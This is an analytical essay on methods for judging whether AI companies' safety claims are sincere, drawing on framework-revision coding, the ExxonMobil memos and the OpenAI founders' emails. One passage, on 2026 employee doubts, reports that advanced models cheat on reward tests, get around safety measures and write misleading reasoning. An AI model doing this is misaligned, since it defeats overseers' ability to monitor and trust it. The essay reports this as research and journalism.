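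Pérez-Urbina's codebook has the most explicit theory. He coined the term "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" for excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He coded each text sentence by sentence, counted the codes per 1,000 words and gave the more forceful ones double weight. The final score is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress, a code with double weight, and four that overvalue efficiency, a code with single weight. Per 1,000 words, the first code scores 3 × 2 = 6 points and the second 2 × 1 = 2, for a total of 8.

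This method corrects for length, unlike the counts of OpenAI's vocabulary, but its weights cause a different problem. A sentence that proposes a technical solution to a danger counts two points for the doctrine, while a sentence that acknowledges a risk counts one point against it. If a chief executive writes one sentence admitting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and another announcing a filter that blocks such requests, the two together move the score towards techno-supremacy, even though a safety specialist might recommend the same filter.

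In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged a risk and then justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina calls this "particularly insidious" when the answer is another technical fix. But most people who raise a problem in an essay also suggest an answer, and people who make software tend to suggest software. To show that commercial interests explain the pattern, he would need comparable texts by writers with nothing to sell, such as academic security researchers.

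### Before and after ChatGPT

Five of the seven authors scored higher on techno-supremacy in their later text than in their earlier one. Four of those five also became more one-sided. Pérez-Urbina connects the shift to the period after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when investment, competition and political support for AI increased.

Five of the seven authors moved upwards, which is weak evidence of a trend. If each author had been equally likely to move in either direction, at least five would have moved upwards about 23% of the time. Most of the pairs also cannot show whether ChatGPT had an effect, because four authors wrote both texts after its launch and one wrote both before. Only Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the investor Vinod Khosla wrote one text before the launch and one after. Both moved strongly towards the doctrine, but two people are a very small sample.

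The corpus also makes recent texts look more extreme than they may be, because most of its texts are recent. Pérez-Urbina observes that four of the five texts that most dismissed or played down concerns date from after the launch. But ten of the 14 texts in the corpus also date from after the launch, so five texts chosen at random would include about 3.6 of them on average.

The occasion for each text probably matters more. Dario Amodei's low-scoring text from 2023 is a speech he gave about Anthropic's safety policy at a government summit on AI safety. His higher-scoring text from 2024 is a long essay about the benefits that AI might bring. These different occasions are enough to explain why the second text is more hopeful, without any change in belief or business strategy. The selection rules made this problem worse, because Pérez-Urbina preferred two different types of text from each author,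 such as a blog post and a newspaper article, which made the texts more varied but harder to compare. He warns that differences between an author's texts may reflect the audience and the occasion, not a change of conviction.

### Tying words to commercial events

A better study of incentives would count reasons rather than words. For every statement about a release, coders could record the decision, the danger cited, the evidence given, the intended audience and any business reason. They could then distinguish companies that add a second reason from those that contradict their first, a distinction American courts also make. Where possible, coders should not know the date or the company, so that they cannot read the text to fit the history they expect. Researchers should use copies of web pages saved at the time and report rates per 1,000 words.

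They would also need to choose the commercial events before looking at the texts. Stanusch and Rogers (2026) studied how the AI industry talked about the technology around one event, when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days in November 2023. A similar study could examine the months before and after a company first sells access to a model.

A comparison company would help rule out causes that affect everyone. In an invented example, company A begins to sell access, and the number of safety reasons it gives for keeping weights closed rises from 0.5 to 2 per 1,000 words. Over the same months, company B's business does not change, but its rate rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Something that affected both companies, such as an alarming new study, may account for an increase of 1, which leaves only 0.5 that might come from A's new business. Even that could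 have another cause if A had received worrying test results of its own, so the researchers would have to record the dates of risk evidence as carefully as those of product launches.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences works best when the decision and the date are the same, as in Zuckerberg's essay and earnings call of July 2025. Mixing sources hides what each audience heard. In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd analysed 44 texts that included OpenAI's own communications, media appearances and journalists' reports. These texts can show which themes surround the company, such as national security and its move from non-profit to commercial work. Researchers would have to analyse each type of text separately to show that OpenAI changes its reasons to suit its listeners.

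Interviews can add what the documents leave out. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combines large-scale text analysis with interviews to study how people talk about AI. An interviewer could ask a company's staff what evidence would have reversed a decision. They might repeat the published reason, though, and some would believe it. Text analysis has a similar limit. Even with good dates and comparison companies, it might show that a company's reasons follow its business more closely than they follow the evidence about risk, but either motivated belief or deliberate reframing would produce that pattern.

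## Comparing versions of safety frameworks

A chief executive's speech and essay can differ simply because their occasions differ. This is much less of a problem with safety frameworks, because a company publishes successive versions of the same document. A reader can compare each promise with the passage that replaced it and check whether the company mentions the difference in its own explanation.

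SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, compared versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues found that both companies had made some commitments vaguer or weaker without clearly saying why. They concluded that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from lowered standards unless companies publish their changes with reasons. Zhu then used this kind of comparison to measure silent revision, which is a material change to a published commitment that the company doesn't identify in its own account of the revision.

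### Tracing a promise

Zhu collected 43 public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu analyzed each commitment separately, whether it was as strong as "we must" or as weak as "we may".

For each commitment in an old version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same subject in the next version and classified the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survived only in a separate document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no predecessor as added, and those that became stricter in one respect but looser in another as weakened.

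A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording that changes none of these is not material.

The last step is to read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change is announced if a reader of that account would learn which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not how it changed. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which tells readers that the timetable changed but not that reviews could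 become less frequent. A change is silent if the account names neither the commitment nor the kind of commitment.

Partial announcements can count either way, so there are two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's February 2026 revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as silent, is therefore 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which counts only the fully silent ones, is 31% (27 of 86). In its announcement, Anthropic discussed at length the loosened pause promise and two new kinds of document, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. It did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need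 stronger safeguards, or that it had moved the commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

### What the companies changed

The full dataset contains 710 commitment instances in twelve pairs of versions from seven developers. Eight pairs came with a company account of the changes, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. Companies clearly announced about a third of these changes, named only the general type of another third, and left out the rest. The share of silent changes was 64% on the strict reading, which requires a clear announcement, and 30% on the lenient reading, which accepts a mention of the general type.

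Across all twelve pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these changes weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table gives examples from five companies.

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | Pause scaling or delay release when safeguards fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk until the required safeguards are ready | Did not mention it |
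| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Continue to enable access for outside researchers and governments | Use outside evaluators at OpenAI's discretion | Did not mention it |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Deploy it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Announced it |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | Evaluate quarterly, or sooner if performance grows sixfold | Assess before launch and evaluate afterwards | Announced it |
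| xAI, February to August 2025 | Have outside testers try to defeat its safeguards | Possibly give vetted testers unredacted documents | None published |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Keep the model's dishonesty rate below 50% on a named test | Apply unspecified risk criteria | None published |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework still promised to pause training of more capable models until stricter security was in place, so Anthropic did not drop its pause commitment in 2024. Meta's earlier framework already allowed release once staff had reduced a model's risk.

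The 75% figure also leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48% of all material changes when additions are included. Both a new "we may" and a new "we must" count as additions, so neither percentage measures whether the frameworks became stricter overall.

Google DeepMind, for example, dropped a numerical threshold between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, a model reached the danger level for speeding up AI research if it made progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 compared progress only with "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and Zhu coded this as a partial announcement.

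The "e.g." made the doubling an example, and under Zhu's own rules, losing an example is usually immaterial. But the old text also specified the years for comparison, and it covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research, while the new text covers only one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of progress would have reached the old level before anyone used it for research, but would reach the new level only once someone did.

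Longer explanations did not reliably announce a larger share of the changes. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and clearly announced 28 of 86 changes, while Google DeepMind's explanation of version 3.1 had 358 words and announced 14 of 27. Across the eight pairs, explanations that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced. That pattern nearly disappears when the number of items is measured against the number of changes, so it is weak evidence that listing more items helps.

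### Why changes go unmentioned

Zhu attributes the uneven gaps to structural secrecy, the effect of specialisation that Vaughan described at NASA. Changelog writers tend to describe the themes they had in mind, such as less prescriptive safeguards, and may not notice every commitment that changed under each theme.

On the strict reading, however, companies left 70% of weakenings (including removals and relocations) silent, but only 52% of strengthenings. Zhu attributes this difference to decoupling, because only decoupling predicts that companies will be quieter about unflattering changes. Neither interpretation establishes intent. The staff who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new programmes they built, and Zhu uses "silent" to describe the public record, not anyone's motives.

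The evidence for decoupling is also weaker than the two percentages suggest. On the lenient reading, companies leave out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so the difference nearly vanishes. But they describe weakenings vaguely more often, with partial announcements for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

Much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google DeepMind, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, which gives some support for a wider pattern, but several pairs have very few strengthenings. In Anthropic's 2026 revision, for example, the rates were 77% for weakenings and 75% for strengthenings, but there were only four strengthenings. The pattern fits decoupling at Google DeepMind better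 than across the industry.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model helped with the first codes for all 710 rows. Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually, spot-checked 45 of the others, corrected one, and accepted the rest. The same model then coded everything three more times, which led Zhu to re-examine 249 disputed rows. Fresh copies of the model also coded those rows without seeing the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows.

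All the model coders therefore came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, so they may make similar mistakes. Their agreement is evidence that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that a person reading a changelog would notice the same things.

The two other models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and which way commitments had moved. They agreed less on whether the company had announced a change, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements concerned the distinction between "announced" and "partially announced", and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

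The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% during the later rounds of review, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. But counting by section lowers the strict rate to 49%, if a whole section counts as announced whenever the company clearly announced any change in it.

Eight pairs are also a small sample, and Anthropic's two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. The pooled rates exclude the most and least transparent cases, which are Anthropic's five revisions with a redline (a copy that marks every edit) and xAI's four revisions with no account of the changes. Zhu had no comparable figures from another regulated industry, so it is unclear whether leaving two-thirds of changes without a clear announcement is unusual.

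### Could weaker promises be better ones?

Early commitments may have been badly drafted, because companies wrote them before they had much experience testing for severe risks. Anthropic gave examples when it revised its policy in 2024. It had completed one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and said the extra time had improved them. The new policy allowed six months. The old policy also required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but Anthropic said its methods could not reliably predict how a model's abilities would change over that range.

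These reasons are believable, partly because Anthropic gave them while admitting that it had not fully complied with its own policy. But it also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, which a company under commercial pressure would want anyway. The admission therefore supports the view that Anthropic changed its mind because of what it had learned, but doesn't rule out that it believed the conclusion because it was convenient.

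The coding method can make drafting problems look like a loss of commitment. Zhu puts "we will" and plain statements of current practice at the top of the scale of firmness, so a commitment that starts there can become less firm but not firmer. Inexperienced authors who begin with absolute promises are therefore likely to weaken some of them. But they could still strengthen a commitment by broadening it or lowering the threshold that triggers it, and companies that are learning should sometimes discover that their rules were too lax. Three revisions strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened: Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (ten to six), Meta's 2026 revision (thirteen to eleven), and xAI's December 2025 revision (three to one).

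How a company fixes an unclear threshold is more informative than the count. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had a threshold based on AI doubling the rate of AI progress. Readers pointed out that Anthropic's could mean doubling either the growth of AI's overall capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the doubling and explained that it meant the first. Google DeepMind may also have found its number hard to apply, but it removed the number without giving that reason, which left outsiders with less to check.

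Anthropic in 2024, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, added similar clauses that let them take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* sets out the usual defence, which is that this adds little danger. That may be correct in a given case, but Stelling and colleagues warn that one company's lower standard can then lower the baseline for the others. Shared learning, imitation or a shared commercial interest would explain the sequence about equally well.

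When a company announces a weaker promise, critics can at least ask for its evidence. OpenAI listed its version of the clause in its changelog, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time of the revision. OpenAI did not list its decision to make outside access discretionary, so a reader of the changelog would not have known to ask about it.

### Legal duties and complete lists

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates how the largest AI developers revise their frameworks. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements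 about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The law requires companies to follow their published framework but lets them rewrite it, which gives them an additional reason to weaken a promise before it becomes burdensome. The law also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so companies have some room to decide which revisions need a justification.

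The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to attach a changelog to every update of their safety framework, with a version number, a date and a description of "how and why" the framework has changed. They must assess the framework at least every twelve months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. They must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to each update within five business days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

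Both sets of rules require companies to explain revisions, but a company can do so in general terms without identifying each commitment it changed. In Zhu's data, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign yet that it has made companies' accounts more complete.

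Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. Anthropic's note on version 3.4 comes close to this, since readers can see which promise changed, in which direction and by how much. According to the note, the company no longer has to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance, and must instead share them with at least 200 employees.

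A list of changes would make it easier to test a company's stated reasons for them. If Google DeepMind had listed its removal of the doubling threshold, outsiders could have asked whether the company had found the threshold impossible to measure and whether its models were approaching it. A regulator could compare the date each clause was weakened with the dates of test results and product launches. The list could not show what staff believed when they made a change.

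Companies and their critics can still disagree about which changes to a safety framework are significant. Anthropic described the two main edits in version 3.1 of its framework as minor clarifications that did not significantly change the policy. Zhu found five material changes in that version and classified four as weakening the policy. Anthropic marked all five in its redline but did not clearly announce two of them in its written notes. A redline therefore prevents omissions, but readers still have to judge which edits matter.

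Independent trackers can catch some of what companies leave out. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit, reported that most of the 16 companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had not fully kept them. Its AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* checked the terms of 48 AI services twice a day from September 2023 to December 2025. Trackers show that a text has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change is material and whether the company disclosed it.

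Saved copies matter most when a company changes a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but in March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number and two material changes. One change narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities to only those that exceed them. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the descriptions of those three.

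A duty to list changes could also lead companies to make fewer specific promises. Google DeepMind would have had to list its removal of "2x", which was easy to miss, but it would have had nothing to list if its framework had never contained a number.

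## Comparing public reasons with internal records

Companies write safety frameworks and changelogs knowing that regulators and critics will read them. Emails, memos and diaries have fewer readers, and some date from before the company chose its public reason, so they can show what people believed at the time. Suppose a company announces in June that it is closing its models because of biological risk. The announcement looks sincere if its staff wrote in March that new test results had alarmed them, but it looks like commercial reframing if they wrote in March, and again in May, that they considered the risk small.

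Private records are less useful for telling whether someone changed her mind because of evidence or because of her incentives, since she would state the belief sincerely in her diary either way. They help with this only if they show how she came to the belief, such as which tests she asked for and which she put off.

### ExxonMobil's memos and advertisements

The best-known study of this kind concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. In 2015 journalists published internal papers in which Exxon's staff had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil accused its critics of picking out misleading statements, posted many of the papers itself, and invited people to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined the documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

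The researchers compared 187 documents, including internal papers, scientific publications and "advertorials". The advertorials were paid advertisements, written like opinion pieces, that Mobil and later ExxonMobil placed in The New York Times. For each document, they recorded whether the writer accepted that climate change was real and caused by people, doubted it, did both, or took no position.

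Because scientists were themselves unsure at first, the researchers treated doubts about whether the world was warming as reasonable in documents up to 1990, and doubts about human responsibility as reasonable up to 1995. Those are the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion. One researcher coded every document. Both separately coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

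| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Expressed unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | At most 5% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications, such as speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Newspaper advertisements | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The percentages cover only documents that took a position. The remaining documents were mixed or expressed doubt that was reasonable at the time.

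The allowance for reasonable doubt matters most for the internal papers, because all but two of them predate the IPCC's 1990 report. Without it, 61% of those papers counted as mixed, 17% as accepting human-caused warming and 22% as doubting it. A 1982 Exxon briefing was typical of the mixed papers. It found "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. In 1997 Mobil told newspaper readers that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Staff had discussed both the case for warming and the doubts about it in private, but the advertisements gave the public mainly the doubts.

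A sincere change of mind explains this gap poorly. Most of the internal papers are older than the advertisements, so ExxonMobil could have changed its mind in between. But the evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger over those years, and a company that followed that evidence would have moved from doubt to acceptance. ExxonMobil's scientists were also publishing papers that accepted human-caused warming in the same years that its advertisements cast doubt on it.

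The internal papers also contain strong evidence that commercial interest shaped Exxon's public statements. In 1980 Exxon's staff noted that public decisions about carbon dioxide "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". By 1988–89 the company's communications plan aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, and the first climate advertisement appeared in 1989. The possibility that climate limits would leave fossil fuels unusable appears in 24 internal papers and other publications, but in none of the advertisements.

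### The company's objections

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and its authors activists. It also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the method. Her main objections, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, were that the investigators did the coding themselves and knew what they were looking for, and that Oreskes had tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. She also complained that they had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although the two merged only in 1999.

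The complaint about the merger is more serious because the internal papers came mainly from Exxon, while the advertisements before 1999 were Mobil's. Comparing them therefore means comparing one company's private beliefs with another's public statements. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered with a 1983 Mobil report that described how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and warned that governments might restrict fuel use.

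In *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) also searched 1,448 advertisements and found 16 from 2000 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming. Twelve of them expressed doubt. The number is small, but these advertisements appeared after the merger, when the advertisers and the scientists worked for the same company.

The wider search also addressed an objection from Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, that the original study covered less than 3% of the company's advertisements in the newspaper. Most of the remaining advertisements were unrelated to climate. Including the relevant ones lowered the share expressing doubt between 1989 and 2004 from 81% to 72%, so the original sample had somewhat overstated the pattern.

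The researchers were less convincing about their own possible bias. In the newspaper article *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) wrote that Oreskes had received no extra payment for the work. They later pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid Neuendorf and used her review in a lawsuit. None of this shows that the coding was fair. Coders with no stake in the result would have been better, although nobody could have hidden from them which documents were advertisements. But the gap is too large for a slight bias to explain. For the advertisements to match the internal papers, the coders would have had to misread about 18 of the 26. The researchers published quotations to support each code, and they say ExxonMobil has not disputed any of them.

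### What OpenAI's founders wrote about openness

No outsider has enough internal papers to repeat this study on an AI company. The closest available evidence is the correspondence that came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found the company in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission. A forum post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects many of the messages, including several about whether OpenAI should share its research.

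OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 with a statement that favoured distributing AI widely and encouraged its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Elon Musk an email warning that open-sourcing AI could be "actually very dangerous", as the trial document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within the hour.

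In an email, Sutskever considered a case in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Publishing everything would then help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. As OpenAI came closer to its goal, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He also called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

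The table sets this exchange beside other private and public statements.

| Date | Writer and audience | Reason for openness | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Sam Altman to Musk | None | Safety: the board should approve the release of dangerous technology |
| December 2015 | OpenAI to the public | Everyone should share in AI | None |
| January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman | Recruiting | Safety, as AI becomes more capable |
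| March 2016 | Brockman, for a magazine | Benefit to the world | Safety, for dangerous technology |
| February 2018 | Musk to Sutskever and Brockman, forwarding another person's email | None | Competition: open research helps Google |
| April 2018 | OpenAI to the public, in its charter | Benefit to society | Safety and security |

The private messages support OpenAI's sincerity in one important respect, because they show that it did not invent the safety reason once it had something to sell. Its founders discussed withholding dangerous technology before the company existed, more than two years before OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing.

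The founders gave recruiting as a reason only in private, and they used it to justify openness, not secrecy. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote of the announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In March 2016 Brockman, one of the founders, drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He repeated Sutskever's view that OpenAI might later withhold dangerous technology, but he said it was currently open because openness benefited the world, and he left out recruiting. C. Wright Mills described this pattern, in which people choose which reasons to give according to who is listening. Leaving out recruiting does not make the public reason false, since researchers who wanted to work in the open may have joined because they, too, thought that openness benefited the world.

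The founders had seen Google as a rival from the start. In May 2015 Altman had told Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for a group outside Google to do it first. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, used this rivalry as an argument against publishing. He wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, and that continuing to publish might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of the charter.

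The sequence fits several explanations. The founders may have announced a belief they had held since 2015. They may have wanted to stop helping Google and publicly given the more respectable of two true reasons. Or competition may have made the danger of publishing seem more pressing to them. The Karpathy email shows that they knew the commercial argument before they published the charter, but not that it persuaded them. Karpathy was also arguing for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, a proposal OpenAI's leaders rejected. An email about a specific paper that OpenAI withheld would be better evidence, especially if the writers discussed who might misuse the paper and which rivals might copy it.

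The 2016 email weakens Sutskever's 2023 claim that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to be so open, which seemed to describe a change of mind. In private, he had expected from the start that OpenAI would become less open. By 2023 he had probably decided that the time had come, or become more willing to say so.

### Notes about money and control

Some of the trial documents concern money more directly. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes private notes that Brockman made in November 2017, when the founders were arguing over OpenAI's legal form. He wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He also thought they should not promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit, because the promise would be "a lie" if they formed a b-corp three months later.

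Internal emails can be worded as carefully as press releases. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He may have changed his mind over the winter, or he may have written what Musk wanted to hear, since Musk had threatened to stop funding the company unless it stayed a non-profit.

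Brockman also told Musk that holding the moral high ground required more work on safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". A person who feared a catastrophe could write that sincerely and still notice that caution was good for the company's reputation. The extracts PC Gamer prints from Brockman's November notes concern ownership and control, not the danger of publishing research. They show that he was thinking about forming a for-profit company well before OpenAI did so in 2019, but they are weak evidence about whether he believed OpenAI's warnings.

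The clearest sign of motivated belief comes from September 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had been careless about the possibility of one person gaining complete control of artificial general intelligence, a danger they took seriously. Under the terms they had almost accepted, that person could have been Musk. They explained that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They had avoided thinking about the danger, rather than lied about it, while the deal looked attractive, and they noticed only when they were about to commit themselves.

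The trial did not decide which of the founders' motives mattered most. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. The judge had also made clear that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI's stated risk reasons were sincere.

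### Employees' doubts in 2026

Journalists can sometimes learn what staff believe without waiting for a lawsuit. Madison Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios in November on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

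The sources gave technical reasons for their fears. Models that learn by trial and error get better at cheating on the tests used to reward them, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the reasoning that models wrote out before acting. The most advanced models now show less of it, and some write misleading reasoning.

This is fairly good evidence that some staff sincerely believe the warnings their companies give in public. Employees of AI companies often own shares, which would probably lose value if the companies could not sell their best models, so commercial reframing is a poor explanation for their fears. Employees also told the Axios reporter that they expected executives to put profits ahead of safety. A company would be unlikely to include that in a planted story, even though a rumour that a model is too powerful to release can serve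 as advertising, as critics said of GPT-2.

That expectation concerns what executives will do and does not show what they believe. Several employees also said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. If so, executives could be releasing models in good faith because they do not understand the test results, which would be a case of structural secrecy. The report does not establish whether this is more common than executives choosing profits over a danger they fully understand. Some executives may also have seen the same results and sincerely judged the risk to be lower, perhaps partly because of their incentives.

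In public, the leaders of both companies sound much like their worried staff. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Executives and employees may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about how much revenue to give up because of it.

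### Who selects the evidence

People in a lawsuit publish the documents that help their case. When OpenAI (2024) answered Musk's lawsuit, it quoted Sutskever's 2016 email in the main text of its post but replaced the words about recruiting with an ellipsis. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) repeated the shortened quotation, while VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* printed the missing words. OpenAI also left out Sutskever's safety argument, which would have made the company look better, probably because the dispute was about what Musk had agreed to, not why OpenAI wanted to be less open. Lawyers can therefore leave out evidence about motive without intending to hide it.

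Musk had his own reasons for selecting documents, since he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI argued that he was suing to damage a rival, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The opposing interests reduce the selection bias a little, because each side had a reason to publish what the other left out. In the ExxonMobil study, the company had released 22 of the 32 internal papers and journalists had released 28, so most came from both. But neither side in a dispute has much reason to publish dull papers that show people gradually changing their minds, and those papers might be the best evidence that the change was genuine.

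Selection is harder to correct when nobody knows who wrote a document. PC Gamer quotes an unsigned note from August 2017 whose author asks, "What will take me to $1B?" The magazine's writer thinks it came from Brockman. He also guesses the date of another document, which discusses becoming "kings" of the AI industry. Notes like these are weak evidence of greed, though they are tempting to use.

Executives also know that a court or a journalist may read their messages one day. When Musk asked Karpathy in 2018 what OpenAI should do, he added, "Happy to talk by phone if that's better." Karpathy replied by email, but other conversations will have left no record. An embarrassing motive in an email is therefore stronger evidence than a respectable one. Sutskever gained nothing by mentioning recruiting, so he probably meant it. A chief executive who writes to colleagues that safety must come first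 may mean it, but she would also want a future judge to find that message. The OpenAI trial has probably made other executives more guarded in writing, since they will have seen texts between Altman and a former executive become material for internet jokes and parody songs, as The Philadelphia Inquirer describes.

People who talk to journalists are not a random sample of a company's staff. If only 5% of employees at an invented company of 2,000 think its models are too dangerous to release, a reporter still has 100 possible sources, more than enough for a story based on two dozen. The story might look the same if 60% thought so. The Axios report shows that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but the number of sources is a poor guide to how many employees share them.

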